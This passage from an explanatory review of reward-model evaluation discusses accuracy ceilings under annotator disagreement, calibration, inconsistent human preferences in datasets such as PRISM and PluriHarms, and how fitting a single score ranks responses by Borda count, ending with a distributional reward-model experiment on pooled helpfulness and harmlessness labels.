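| Designers, with others in their group of five | 57.6% | 58–70% | 61.1%, the five designers' majority |
| Half of a speech panel, with the other half | 53% | 53–62% | 52.8%, the full panel's majority |

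### Recalculating the ceiling for TASTE

Zhu and colleagues recruited two groups of five designers. For each prompt, a designer compared the outputs of four image generators in all six possible pairs, judging a single criterion such as typography or colour harmony. Each of the nine criteria had 80 prompts, which gave 4,320 pairs. The designers voted 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

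Zhu and colleagues give two ceilings on model accuracy. They describe the first, "leave-one-out", as a single designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, and calculate it as the larger vote count divided by five, which gives 0.741. The second, 0.767, assumes that a model matches every 5–0 and 4–1 verdict and guesses on 3–2 splits. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 0.611, and none of nine existing systems exceeded 0.543. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their trained model is about 13 points below the level of a single designer.

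Despite its name, the leave-one-out formula counts each designer's own vote in the majority used to score that designer. On a 3–2 pair, it gives an accuracy of 60% because three of the five designers are in the majority. Leaving out one of those three makes the remaining vote a 2–2 tie. Leaving out a designer in the minority leaves a 3–1 majority for the response that designer rejected. If a tie counts as one half, accuracy on 3–2 pairs is therefore 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 0 = 0.3.

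| Vote split | Share of pairs | Published formula | With the designer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |

The figure of about 0.60 is recalculated from the published vote splits and does not appear in the TASTE paper. A simple check is to assume that each designer votes by tossing a coin. The votes would then split 5–0 on 6.25% of pairs, 4–1 on 31.25% and 3–2 on 62.5%. No model can predict a coin toss more than half the time, so the ceiling should be 50%. The corrected calculation gives exactly that, while both published methods give 69%.

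By this estimate, the trained model predicted the panel's choices about as well as another designer would have. The comparison slightly favors the model because its target was a five-person majority with no ties. If the designers voted independently, a sixth designer would have matched that majority on roughly 61–62% of pairs, still very close to the model's 61.1%.

However, a model can match a designer and still be below the ceiling. Agreement of 57.6% is compatible with a ceiling of up to 70% for one designer's choice and 83% for a five-person majority. The model had room to improve on the unanimous pairs, where it matched the panel only 65.3% of the time and a perfect model would have matched it at least 82% of the time. The 82% allows for pairs on which all five designers happened to choose the less popular response, which occurs on at most 1 pair in 32, even if they are guessing.

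Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement came from factions, meaning groups of designers with consistent but incompatible tastes. They looked for majority cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. They argue that factions would raise the rate above this and that a weak shared taste would lower it. The observed rates ranged from 6.2% to 15.0% across the nine criteria, and four were significantly below the random rate. They conclude that there were no factions.

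A low cycle rate doesn't establish that the designers share a taste and differ only by individual noise, because it also fits a panel divided into two camps. If five designers split into two camps and everyone in a camp ranks the designs the same way, the majority always follows the larger camp's ranking, so no cycles appear. Three camps can produce cycles if their rankings differ in the right way. The paper does report a persistent dissenter in the group judging aesthetics, where the same designer belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria.

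### Estimating the ceiling and scoring on separate annotators

The error in TASTE comes from using the same votes both to decide what people prefer and to measure how predictable they are. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. It estimates the ceiling from one group's labels and uses the other group's labels to test both the model and an ideal predictor based on the first group.

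Separating the annotators who determine the majority from those used to test it matters most when there are few annotators. With three votes on an evenly split pair, the majority gets 75% of the votes on average, so a naive estimate of the ceiling is 75% instead of 50%. If 80% of annotators would prefer one response, the naive estimate is 84%, while the true ceiling is 80%. Using the majority of the three annotators to predict a fourth gives 74%, which is too low because the majority of three sometimes prefers the less popular response. The naive method overestimates the ceiling on average and the separated method underestimates it, so reporting both gives a range that should contain the ceiling, apart from sampling error.

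The share of a model's error that annotator disagreement makes unavoidable can be hard to estimate. Inoshita estimated it for a standard classifier on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 annotators each. Depending on the estimation method, the ratio of unavoidable error to actual error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. Inoshita treats a ratio above 1 as a warning of a faulty estimate or leaked test labels, not as superhuman performance. The only claim that passed all the checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. Inoshita also separates accuracy on one random annotator's label from accuracy on majority labels, because the two have different ceilings.

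*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same practice on a smaller scale, withholding one annotator at a time from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human comparisons. When the remaining annotators all favoured the same response, the more strongly they preferred it, the more likely the withheld annotator was to favour it too. This result leaves out pairs on which the remaining annotators disagreed. As the paper acknowledges, it also doesn't show whether a strong preference reflects a large difference in quality or an unusually easy comparison.

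### Comparing predicted probabilities with vote shares

Matching a narrow majority raises a reward model's accuracy as much as matching a unanimous vote. A more informative test is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula derives from its scores match how often people choose each response. For example, among all the pairs where a calibrated model gives one response an 80% chance of being chosen, annotators choose that response 80% of the time.

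Developers can run this test with only one label per pair. Bai and colleagues grouped held-out comparisons by the difference between the two responses' scores and checked how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. Good calibration lets a developer predict how often similar crowdworkers would prefer one response to another, at least for scores within the range tested.

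Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but imperfectly with their benchmark accuracy. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give an example of two models with nearly equal accuracy but very different calibration. Using the PersonalLLM dataset, they trained one model on the share of votes for each response and the other on majority labels alone. On the human votes in PPE, the first had an accuracy of 59.2% and an average loss of 0.73, while the second had an accuracy of 59.5% and an average loss of 1.25. A model that gave every response a 50% chance would have had a loss of 0.69, so the model trained on majority labels must have been very confident in many of its wrong predictions. This pattern tends to hold across the paper's datasets, but there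 are exceptions. With MultiPref, majority labels improved both accuracy and a related measure of error on RewardBench but worsened both on PPE.

A model can be calibrated over groups of pairs and still be wrong about individual pairs. In the second invented dataset, a model could give a 68% chance to the popular response on every unanimous pair and to one of the two responses on every evenly split pair. It would be right 68% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it would be wrong about the vote share on every pair. Several votes per pair allow a stricter test.

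In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) define such a test for a set of reward functions that each rank the responses differently. The weighted share of reward functions that favour A should match the share of annotators who favour A, and the error is the average squared difference between the two. They prove that the number of reward functions needed to keep the error at or below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, so a small set can represent a large population's votes fairly well.

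This test also needs enough annotators. Suppose the true share is 80% and the model predicts exactly that. With five votes, the observed share will typically differ from the true share by about 18 points. The expected squared error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032, even though the prediction is perfect. Halpern and colleagues prove that the error measured on a finite set of votes is a biased estimate of the true error, so it needs correcting before anyone compares it with zero.

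### Mistakes or differences in values

A reward model at the accuracy ceiling always picks the response that more of these annotators would choose, unless they are evenly split. If its predictions also match the vote shares, it has learned how divided the annotators are. Neither result shows why the minority voted as it did.

Suppose 80% of votes favor response A over response B. Every annotator might prefer A but choose B by mistake one time in five, or four fifths of them might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. Halpern and colleagues point out that once the annotators' identities are removed, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares. Collecting votes from new annotators would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not distinguish these cases. Researchers can identify mistakes only by asking the same annotators again, and differences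 in values only by knowing who the annotators are and what they were trying to judge.

Some evidence suggests that not all disagreement is error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as unclear tasks or differing tastes in style. In *IsoVRBench*, raters ranked the three video generators consistently within a single pass through the comparisons, but the rankings differed between passes, which caused the low agreement. Careless clicking would also have made the rankings within a pass inconsistent.

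The reason annotators disagree affects what a developer should do with an accurate model. If the minority votes are mistakes, following the majority corrects them. If they reflect settled preferences for shorter answers or blunter advice, the same model consistently favors the response that one person in five likes less. The majority can also be wrong. If 80% of annotators fail to notice that a painkiller dose is too high for a child, a reward model reaches the highest possible accuracy on that comparison by preferring the response that recommends the overdose.

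## Whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice

Asking an annotator to judge the same pair twice tests reliability, which is how consistently a procedure gives the same answer when repeated. Validity is how well the answer measures what people take it to measure. An annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly reliable, and a reward model could learn to predict all of that annotator's labels. But the labels would not be a valid measure of which response is more helpful, because they record only which is longer.

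*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

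These people judged answers to their own questions, so they had more reason than a contractor to hold a settled view. But a second judgment of "about the same" counted as a change, so some mismatches were not reversals. With 75 comparisons, chance could move the overall figure by about 11 points either way, and could also explain the gap between strong and slight preferences.

If we ignore ties and treat a person's two answers as independent draws, the earlier bound on accuracy applies here too. Even a model built for one person would, on average, predict a single answer correctly no more than 68% to 80% of the time. The reward model in the same paper reached 72.8%, but only on strong preferences, because the paper excluded slight ones as too inconsistent.

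Some judgments are steadier, such as how similar two responses are, which is closer to a fact about the texts than a preference is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators' similarity ratings remained highly stable when they repeated the task after a substantial delay with the order reversed.

### Answers without a settled preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research and psychology to explain why people's answers change. One explanation is that the person has no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was so low that many people seemed to have answered at random. Such answers are called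 non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers can shift dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option, which annotators who have to choose A or B don't have.

Another explanation is that people form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two gambles and to put a price on each. Many people chose the gamble that was more likely to win but put a higher price on the other, which offered a larger prize. Their apparent preference depended on how the researchers asked for it. Slovic's 1995 article "The Construction of Preference" gave this idea its usual name.

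Unlike a non-attitude, which contains no preference to learn, a constructed preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable.

Asking an annotator the same question twice can't detect every problem with validity. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer both times, but a developer who pooled their labels would be mixing measurements of two different things.

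In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold to a choice between two AI responses. Fifty participants compared pairs from Anthropic's published data, then explained some of their choices while looking at the response they had picked. In 200 trials, Wu secretly displayed the rejected response instead, and participants did not object in 91% of them. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the rejected response as specific and accurate when it was shown instead, even though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

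People can evidently give reasons for a choice they didn't make, so a written justification is weak evidence of a settled preference. The experiment did not test whether participants would choose differently if asked again. Some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

### Repeated and reworded items in two datasets

Most preference datasets can't be used to measure consistency, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two datasets that allow at least a partial check. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and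 colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of closely similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

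They then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including "Hello", reasoning that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting that varied so much. They classified 14, including the Kanye West answer, as constructed preferences, because a reader could see the answer as either balanced or evasive. In four cases the person seemed not to have read the response, and in one the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

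PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. For those three pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

| Request, in two wordings | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
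|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

They also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the less consistent half.

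### What the figures count

Several of these results are weaker than they first appear. The 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from all seven pairs of prompts, including four where the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful and expected the ratings to differ. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the person rated that prompt higher by more than 15 points, which the paper's appendix classifies as consistent. Excluding these cases lowers the inconsistency rate from 35.7% to about 20%.

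The PRISM rate is also uncertain. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so real differences between the responses may justify some of the score differences in the other 71. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and an inconsistency rate of 54.9% instead of 19.9%. The larger set probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

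The 57% figure for non-attitudes describes only the 44 cases selected for large disagreements. It isn't the share of PRISM ratings, or of annotators, without real opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't estimate that share. They also classified the cases themselves, using their own judgment of whether a preference was plausible. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but the type of content was one of their criteria.

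Participants who rated identical text twice may not have been doing the same task each time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses sampled from the same model. Two short replies could have been identical, and a participant may then have forced a difference between their scores. The same reply can also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

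For the measure behind the reversed verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how widely each annotator's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy. They divided this by the variation expected from grouping that annotator's ratings at random. The measure does not involve repeated answers. A high ratio could indicate erratic judgment, but it could also come from an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones. An annotator who rates every prompt on a theme as very harmful would look consistent.

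The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) reached by panels drawn from everyone, and panels drawn from the less consistent half reversed 11. The reported 18.6% appears to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The simulation didn't include panels drawn from a randomly chosen half, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would have changed just from drawing from a smaller pool.

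The results are also only indirect evidence about reward model training. A reward model usually learns from choices between responses, but both datasets contain scores on a scale, and PluriHarms participants rated prompts rather than responses. Someone's use of the scale can drift without changing which of two responses they prefer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scale adds noise within each person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one.

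Some people give very different scores to identical or nearly identical material, but the evidence doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary preference data or how often it happens because the person has no preference.

### Noise models, averaging and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies to their argument, including that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each annotator a separate reliability parameter. They answer that developers should handle each cause differently, by discarding non-attitudes, improving questions that produce constructed preferences, and keeping real disagreements about values. They add that inconsistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful, so their errors don't simply cancel out.

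The first part of this answer is stronger, because a developer can't use a noise parameter to decide whether to discard an answer or rewrite the question. The claim about direction depends on the ratio described above, which may count careful distinctions as inconsistency. A statistical model could also represent lenient raters by giving each annotator a separate baseline.

Averaging over many judgments removes random errors, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it leaves errors that depend on the conditions of the task. Their reworded prompts illustrate both. On the question about app security, 22.2% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two wordings, yet the averages differed by only 1.1. On the reactor question, the averages differed by 14.9, and adding annotators would not remove a shift that affects people in the same direction. The wording may not be the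 only cause of that shift. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and people may have judged the two reactor prompts to be different requests, since the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second describes maximising power.

Inattention is a simpler explanation, but it probably doesn't account for all the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. Still, people who pass an attention check can skim the next item. One participant gave scores of 91 and 50 to the same response, which only repeated the prompt. That is hard to explain if they had read it closely.

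The paper also argues that repeating questions is affordable. In its example, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. These repeats would be enough to find annotators who answer nearly at random, but they would not show that a question is misleading if an annotator answers it the same way each time.

### Changing the question, the training and the beliefs

Experiments that change the labelling task give more direct evidence that the task affects the labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rules of a simple driving game and asked them to compare short paths on a grid. The car lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination, so one path could collect more points immediately while another made better progress towards the destination.

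The study tested whether researchers could influence people to judge a path by its immediate points or by the quality of its decisions. The rules of the game stayed the same, so any effect had to come from how people turned their knowledge of the points into a preference.

In one experiment, three groups differed only in the question they were asked. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards the path with more points. The decision-making question produced no significant shift, but with nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

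Training had a clearer effect. The researchers taught people to calculate either the points collected on a path or how far the path fell short of the best possible play. With ten people per group, both kinds of training moved choices significantly towards the measure taught. When people then judged paths in an unfamiliar game, the training on points still had an effect, but the training on shortfall, which was harder, did not. In a larger experiment, with about 40 people per group, displaying one of these quantities beside the paths changed people's choices, even though nobody told them to use it.

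Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this influence useful because labels that fit an algorithm's assumptions can help it learn the intended goal. In most of their experiments, a reward function learned from the altered labels led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from the control group's labels. Their results also show that a reward function can reflect the question annotators were asked and the training they received.

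Beliefs about an AI system's ability can also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one drive was faster but riskier if the car made a mistake, and the other was slower and safer. Before starting, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither.

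People who had watched the crash preferred the cautious drives more than people who had watched the competent driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group, after the researchers excluded many participants. It used only answers given with extreme confidence.

The preference for caution may be sensible, since someone who expects the car to make mistakes has reason to prefer that it avoid a manoeuvre a better driver could perform. But the label records only the choice, so a reward model can't distinguish a liking for slow driving from distrust of this particular car. If the car improves, the same person might choose differently.

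These experiments used game paths and driving videos, so the size of their effects may not carry over to written responses. They do show that labels can change because of the task or people's beliefs about the system, even when nobody has tried to change what people want.

### Why held-out accuracy can reward a wording effect

Random inconsistency in training labels has little effect on held-out accuracy. When Wu trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in a random 10% of pairs, accuracy on an unchanged test set fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Random errors give a reward model no consistent pattern to learn, and the correct labels still outnumber them.

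A stable effect of instruction wording gives the reward model a pattern to learn, and the same pattern appears in the test labels because developers normally collect all their labels with the same instructions and then set some aside for testing. For example, if the instructions lead annotators to favour longer responses, a reward model that learns to favour length will predict the test labels better.

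Suppose annotators judge 80 of 100 test pairs the same way however the developer words the question, and two reward models get all 80 right. On the other 20 pairs, one model scores the longer response higher and the other scores both responses equally, which counts as half correct. The table shows each model's expected accuracy over all 100 pairs.

| How annotators answer the other 20 pairs | Model that favours length | Model that scores both equally |
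|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 90% |
| Always the longer response, because of the wording | 100% | 90% |
| Always the shorter response, under another wording | 80% | 90% |

With the original wording, the first model's held-out accuracy is ten points higher. Repeating the questions would not expose the problem, because annotators would give the same answers again. Recruiting new annotators would not expose it either if the wording affected them in the same way.

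A developer could look for such an effect by collecting some test labels with a different but equally reasonable wording of the question. If accuracy fell by more than annotators' ordinary inconsistency could explain, the reward model would have learned something specific to the original wording. Wu's experiment doesn't test this, because the swaps were unrelated to wording and did not change the test labels. The grid experiments come closer, but their reward functions scored paths in a game instead of text. Even a clear difference between wordings would not show which one came closer to what people prefer, or whether they had a settled preference.

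## What a single score hides when labels from different people and purposes are pooled

The wording of a question can change a label without appearing in the reward model's training data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such influence "hidden context". They ask what a reward model learns when developers fit a single score to labels pooled from many contexts.

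They write the value of response a as u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden context. The annotator's choice depends on both a and z, but the reward model receives only a. If z varies from one label to the next, the share of labels that favour a over b is

$$p(a,b) = P_z\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big)$$

with ties counting as one half. Hidden context can come from four sources:

- different people, in which case z is the annotator's identity
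- several objectives, as when some annotators choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one
- partial observation, where annotators know something the model does not receive, such as the date
- error, where z is a random slip in the annotator's estimate of each response's value

A 60–40 split between two responses looks the same in the training data whichever source produced it.

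### Why one score ranks responses by Borda count

Take all the possible responses to one prompt, and suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons in which every pair comes up equally often. Raising the score of response A makes the model more confident that A wins each of its comparisons. This lowers the loss on the comparisons A won and raises it on the ones A lost. Training settles where the two effects balance, which is where

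$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

Here û is the fitted score and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a difference in scores. The left side adds up A's predicted chances of beating each of the other responses, and the right side adds up its actual win rates against them. Dividing both sides by the number of other responses gives A's predicted and actual average win rates. The actual average is called A's Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates this way. A fitted reward model therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

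The order of the scores must then match the order of the Borda counts. Suppose A had a higher Borda count than B but not a higher score. The formula would give A no better chance than B against any third response, and at most an even chance against B itself. A's predicted average would then be no higher than B's, which contradicts the balance condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the result also holds when training includes a common penalty on large scores.

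Their paper includes an example in which this ranking is surprising. Sixty percent of people value response A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value response B at 3, and the other 10%, who all value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values response C at 2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the resulting preferences gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | People who prefer the first response | Probability from the fitted scores |
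|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% |
| A against C | 60% | 74% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 65%, so the fitted model ranks B first. Yet most people prefer A to B and A to C, and A's average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for B. The fitted model would correctly predict about 63% of individual choices, while a model that ranked the responses A, B, C would correctly predict 70%. So even with unlimited data, a model that minimises the training loss can be less accurate than the best possible model.

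The ranking also depends on which responses developers chose to compare. Without response C, A would have won 60% of its comparisons and ranked first.

### When the minority cares more

Held-out accuracy would at least favour the better ranking in that example, but it favours the worse one in another of their examples, about an assistant that helps students apply to college in the United States. The company that runs it asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else.

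Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, because it wastes a little of their time, and 20% gain 20 units, because it helps them afford college. The average effect of showing it is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = +3.2$$

With two responses, Borda count is the same as majority rule, so the reward model ranks the response without the aid information first. Its held-out accuracy is 80%, the highest possible on these labels, while a model that ranked the response with the aid information first would score 20%. Checking calibration would not reveal a problem either, since a model that gives the response without the information an 80% chance of being preferred matches the vote share exactly.

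If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 20, showing the information would have an average effect of −0.4, so leaving it out would be better. Every user would still vote the same way, so no method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two situations.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this observation as a theorem. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any fixed learning method produces the same ranking for both, and that ranking must be wrong about average utility for at least one of them. This holds even with unlimited comparisons.

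The two rankings do agree under certain conditions. Each response's utility in a given context differs from its average utility by some amount. If these differences are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, and small differences can occur, the fitted scores rank the responses by average utility. Random slips in judgment might satisfy these conditions. The grant example does not, because the differences have a different distribution for each response. Leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone, while showing it is worth 4.2 less than its average to most users and 16.8 more than its average to the rest.

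The paper also shows that Borda count is equivalent to finding a response's percentile among all the available responses for each person, then averaging the percentiles. This loses the intensity of preferences, because a response that someone values far above the next best one gets the same percentile as a response they like only slightly more. A model fitted by least squares to people's ratings of each response's value would recover the average value. But that assumes people can report value on a common scale, and the inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms give reason to doubt it.

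### The case for Borda count

Borda count has defenders because it can favour an option that everyone ranks fairly high over one that a majority ranks first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Borda count adds up each colour's wins across all the comparisons, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, since most of the group would choose blue. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people like blue least. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning as collective decision-making, An and Du (2026) write that Borda count favours consensus candidates. They suggest that it may partly explain why trained models feel like "the safe average".

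*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cites the political theorist David Miller's argument that Borda count often works well, but that key decisions about values might call for majority rule. On this view, Borda count could be reasonable for choosing the clearest explanation of a mathematics problem but less reasonable for deciding how an assistant should discuss a conspiracy theory.

Borda count also satisfies Pareto optimality, meaning that it never ranks B above A when everyone prefers A (*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, 2024). That guarantee, like the theorem about fitted scores, assumes that training can give any response any score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that the best-fitting reward can violate even Pareto optimality if it must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Real reward models fall between these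 cases, because their last layer computes a weighted sum but training usually adjusts the features too. They are also trained on few comparisons for any one prompt and have to generalise from similar prompts, so Borda count describes the ranking that minimises the training loss more reliably than the ranking a particular model produces.

Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. If the three people who like blue best marked green as better than red, red's total would fall to 4, green's would rise to 5 and blue would win with 6. Contractors have little reason to do this, but users who vote on responses from a product they depend on might. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal it, because the same people would supply the test votes.

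For developers who reject Borda count, An and Du describe training losses that approximate other voting rules, including one that ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. These rules use the same comparisons, so none of them can distinguish a mild preference from an urgent one.

Giving more weight to urgent preferences is also risky, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose a fifth of users would love answers that mock a rival group and everyone else would mildly dislike them. Maximising average utility would then mean choosing the mockery, just as it meant choosing the information about student aid. This is a moral choice, as counting votes is, and it also requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

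Hidden context matters less if annotators share a taste and differ only by random error. The TASTE study found no sign that its designers split into groups with different tastes, though its test could have missed two opposed groups. If disagreement is noise of the kind the theorem allows, pooling the labels does not harm the ranking.

### An experiment with two labelling objectives

To test the effect of pooling, Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The prompt usually made it clear which instructions the annotator had followed, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 followed the same objective as the original annotator, it agreed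 with the human label 63% of the time.

Alongside ordinary reward models, they trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution, and estimates the chance that A beats B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, "categorical" version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The width of the distribution is meant to reflect how much the value of a response changes with hidden context, rather than a shortage of training data.

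The researchers then calculated what share of the total variance in scores came from differences between responses' means, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the normal version, the share was 0.89 when they trained on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on the two pooled. For the categorical version, the shares were 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness, and 0.41 for the pooled labels. The pooled training data did not indicate that the labels came from two objectives.

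They also tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other was not. The table shows how often each model scored the unsafe response higher, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Training labels | What the ranking uses | Unsafe response ranked higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
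|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean of the normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | 1st percentile of the normal distribution | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Mean of the categorical distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | 1st percentile of the categorical distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

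The last two rows describe the same trained model. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile means judging each one by how badly it might score in an unfavourable context. An unsafe answer can score well on average because it is helpful, but it scores low in contexts where the annotator was looking for harm. Switching from the average to the 1st percentile cut the number of unsafe choices from about 60 to 25 out of 187 but left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have seen no difference.

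This is good evidence that a test of helpfulness can miss a large difference in safety, but weaker evidence about ordinary training data. The researchers deliberately hid the objective when they relabelled the data, whereas the original prompts would often have revealed it, and a language model supplied half the labels. When the distributional models ranked responses by mean score, both chose the unsafe response more often than the ordinary model did. They had an advantage only after the researchers changed the ranking rule. The model with the best safety result was two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model trained on the same data.

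### Predicting a spread of scores

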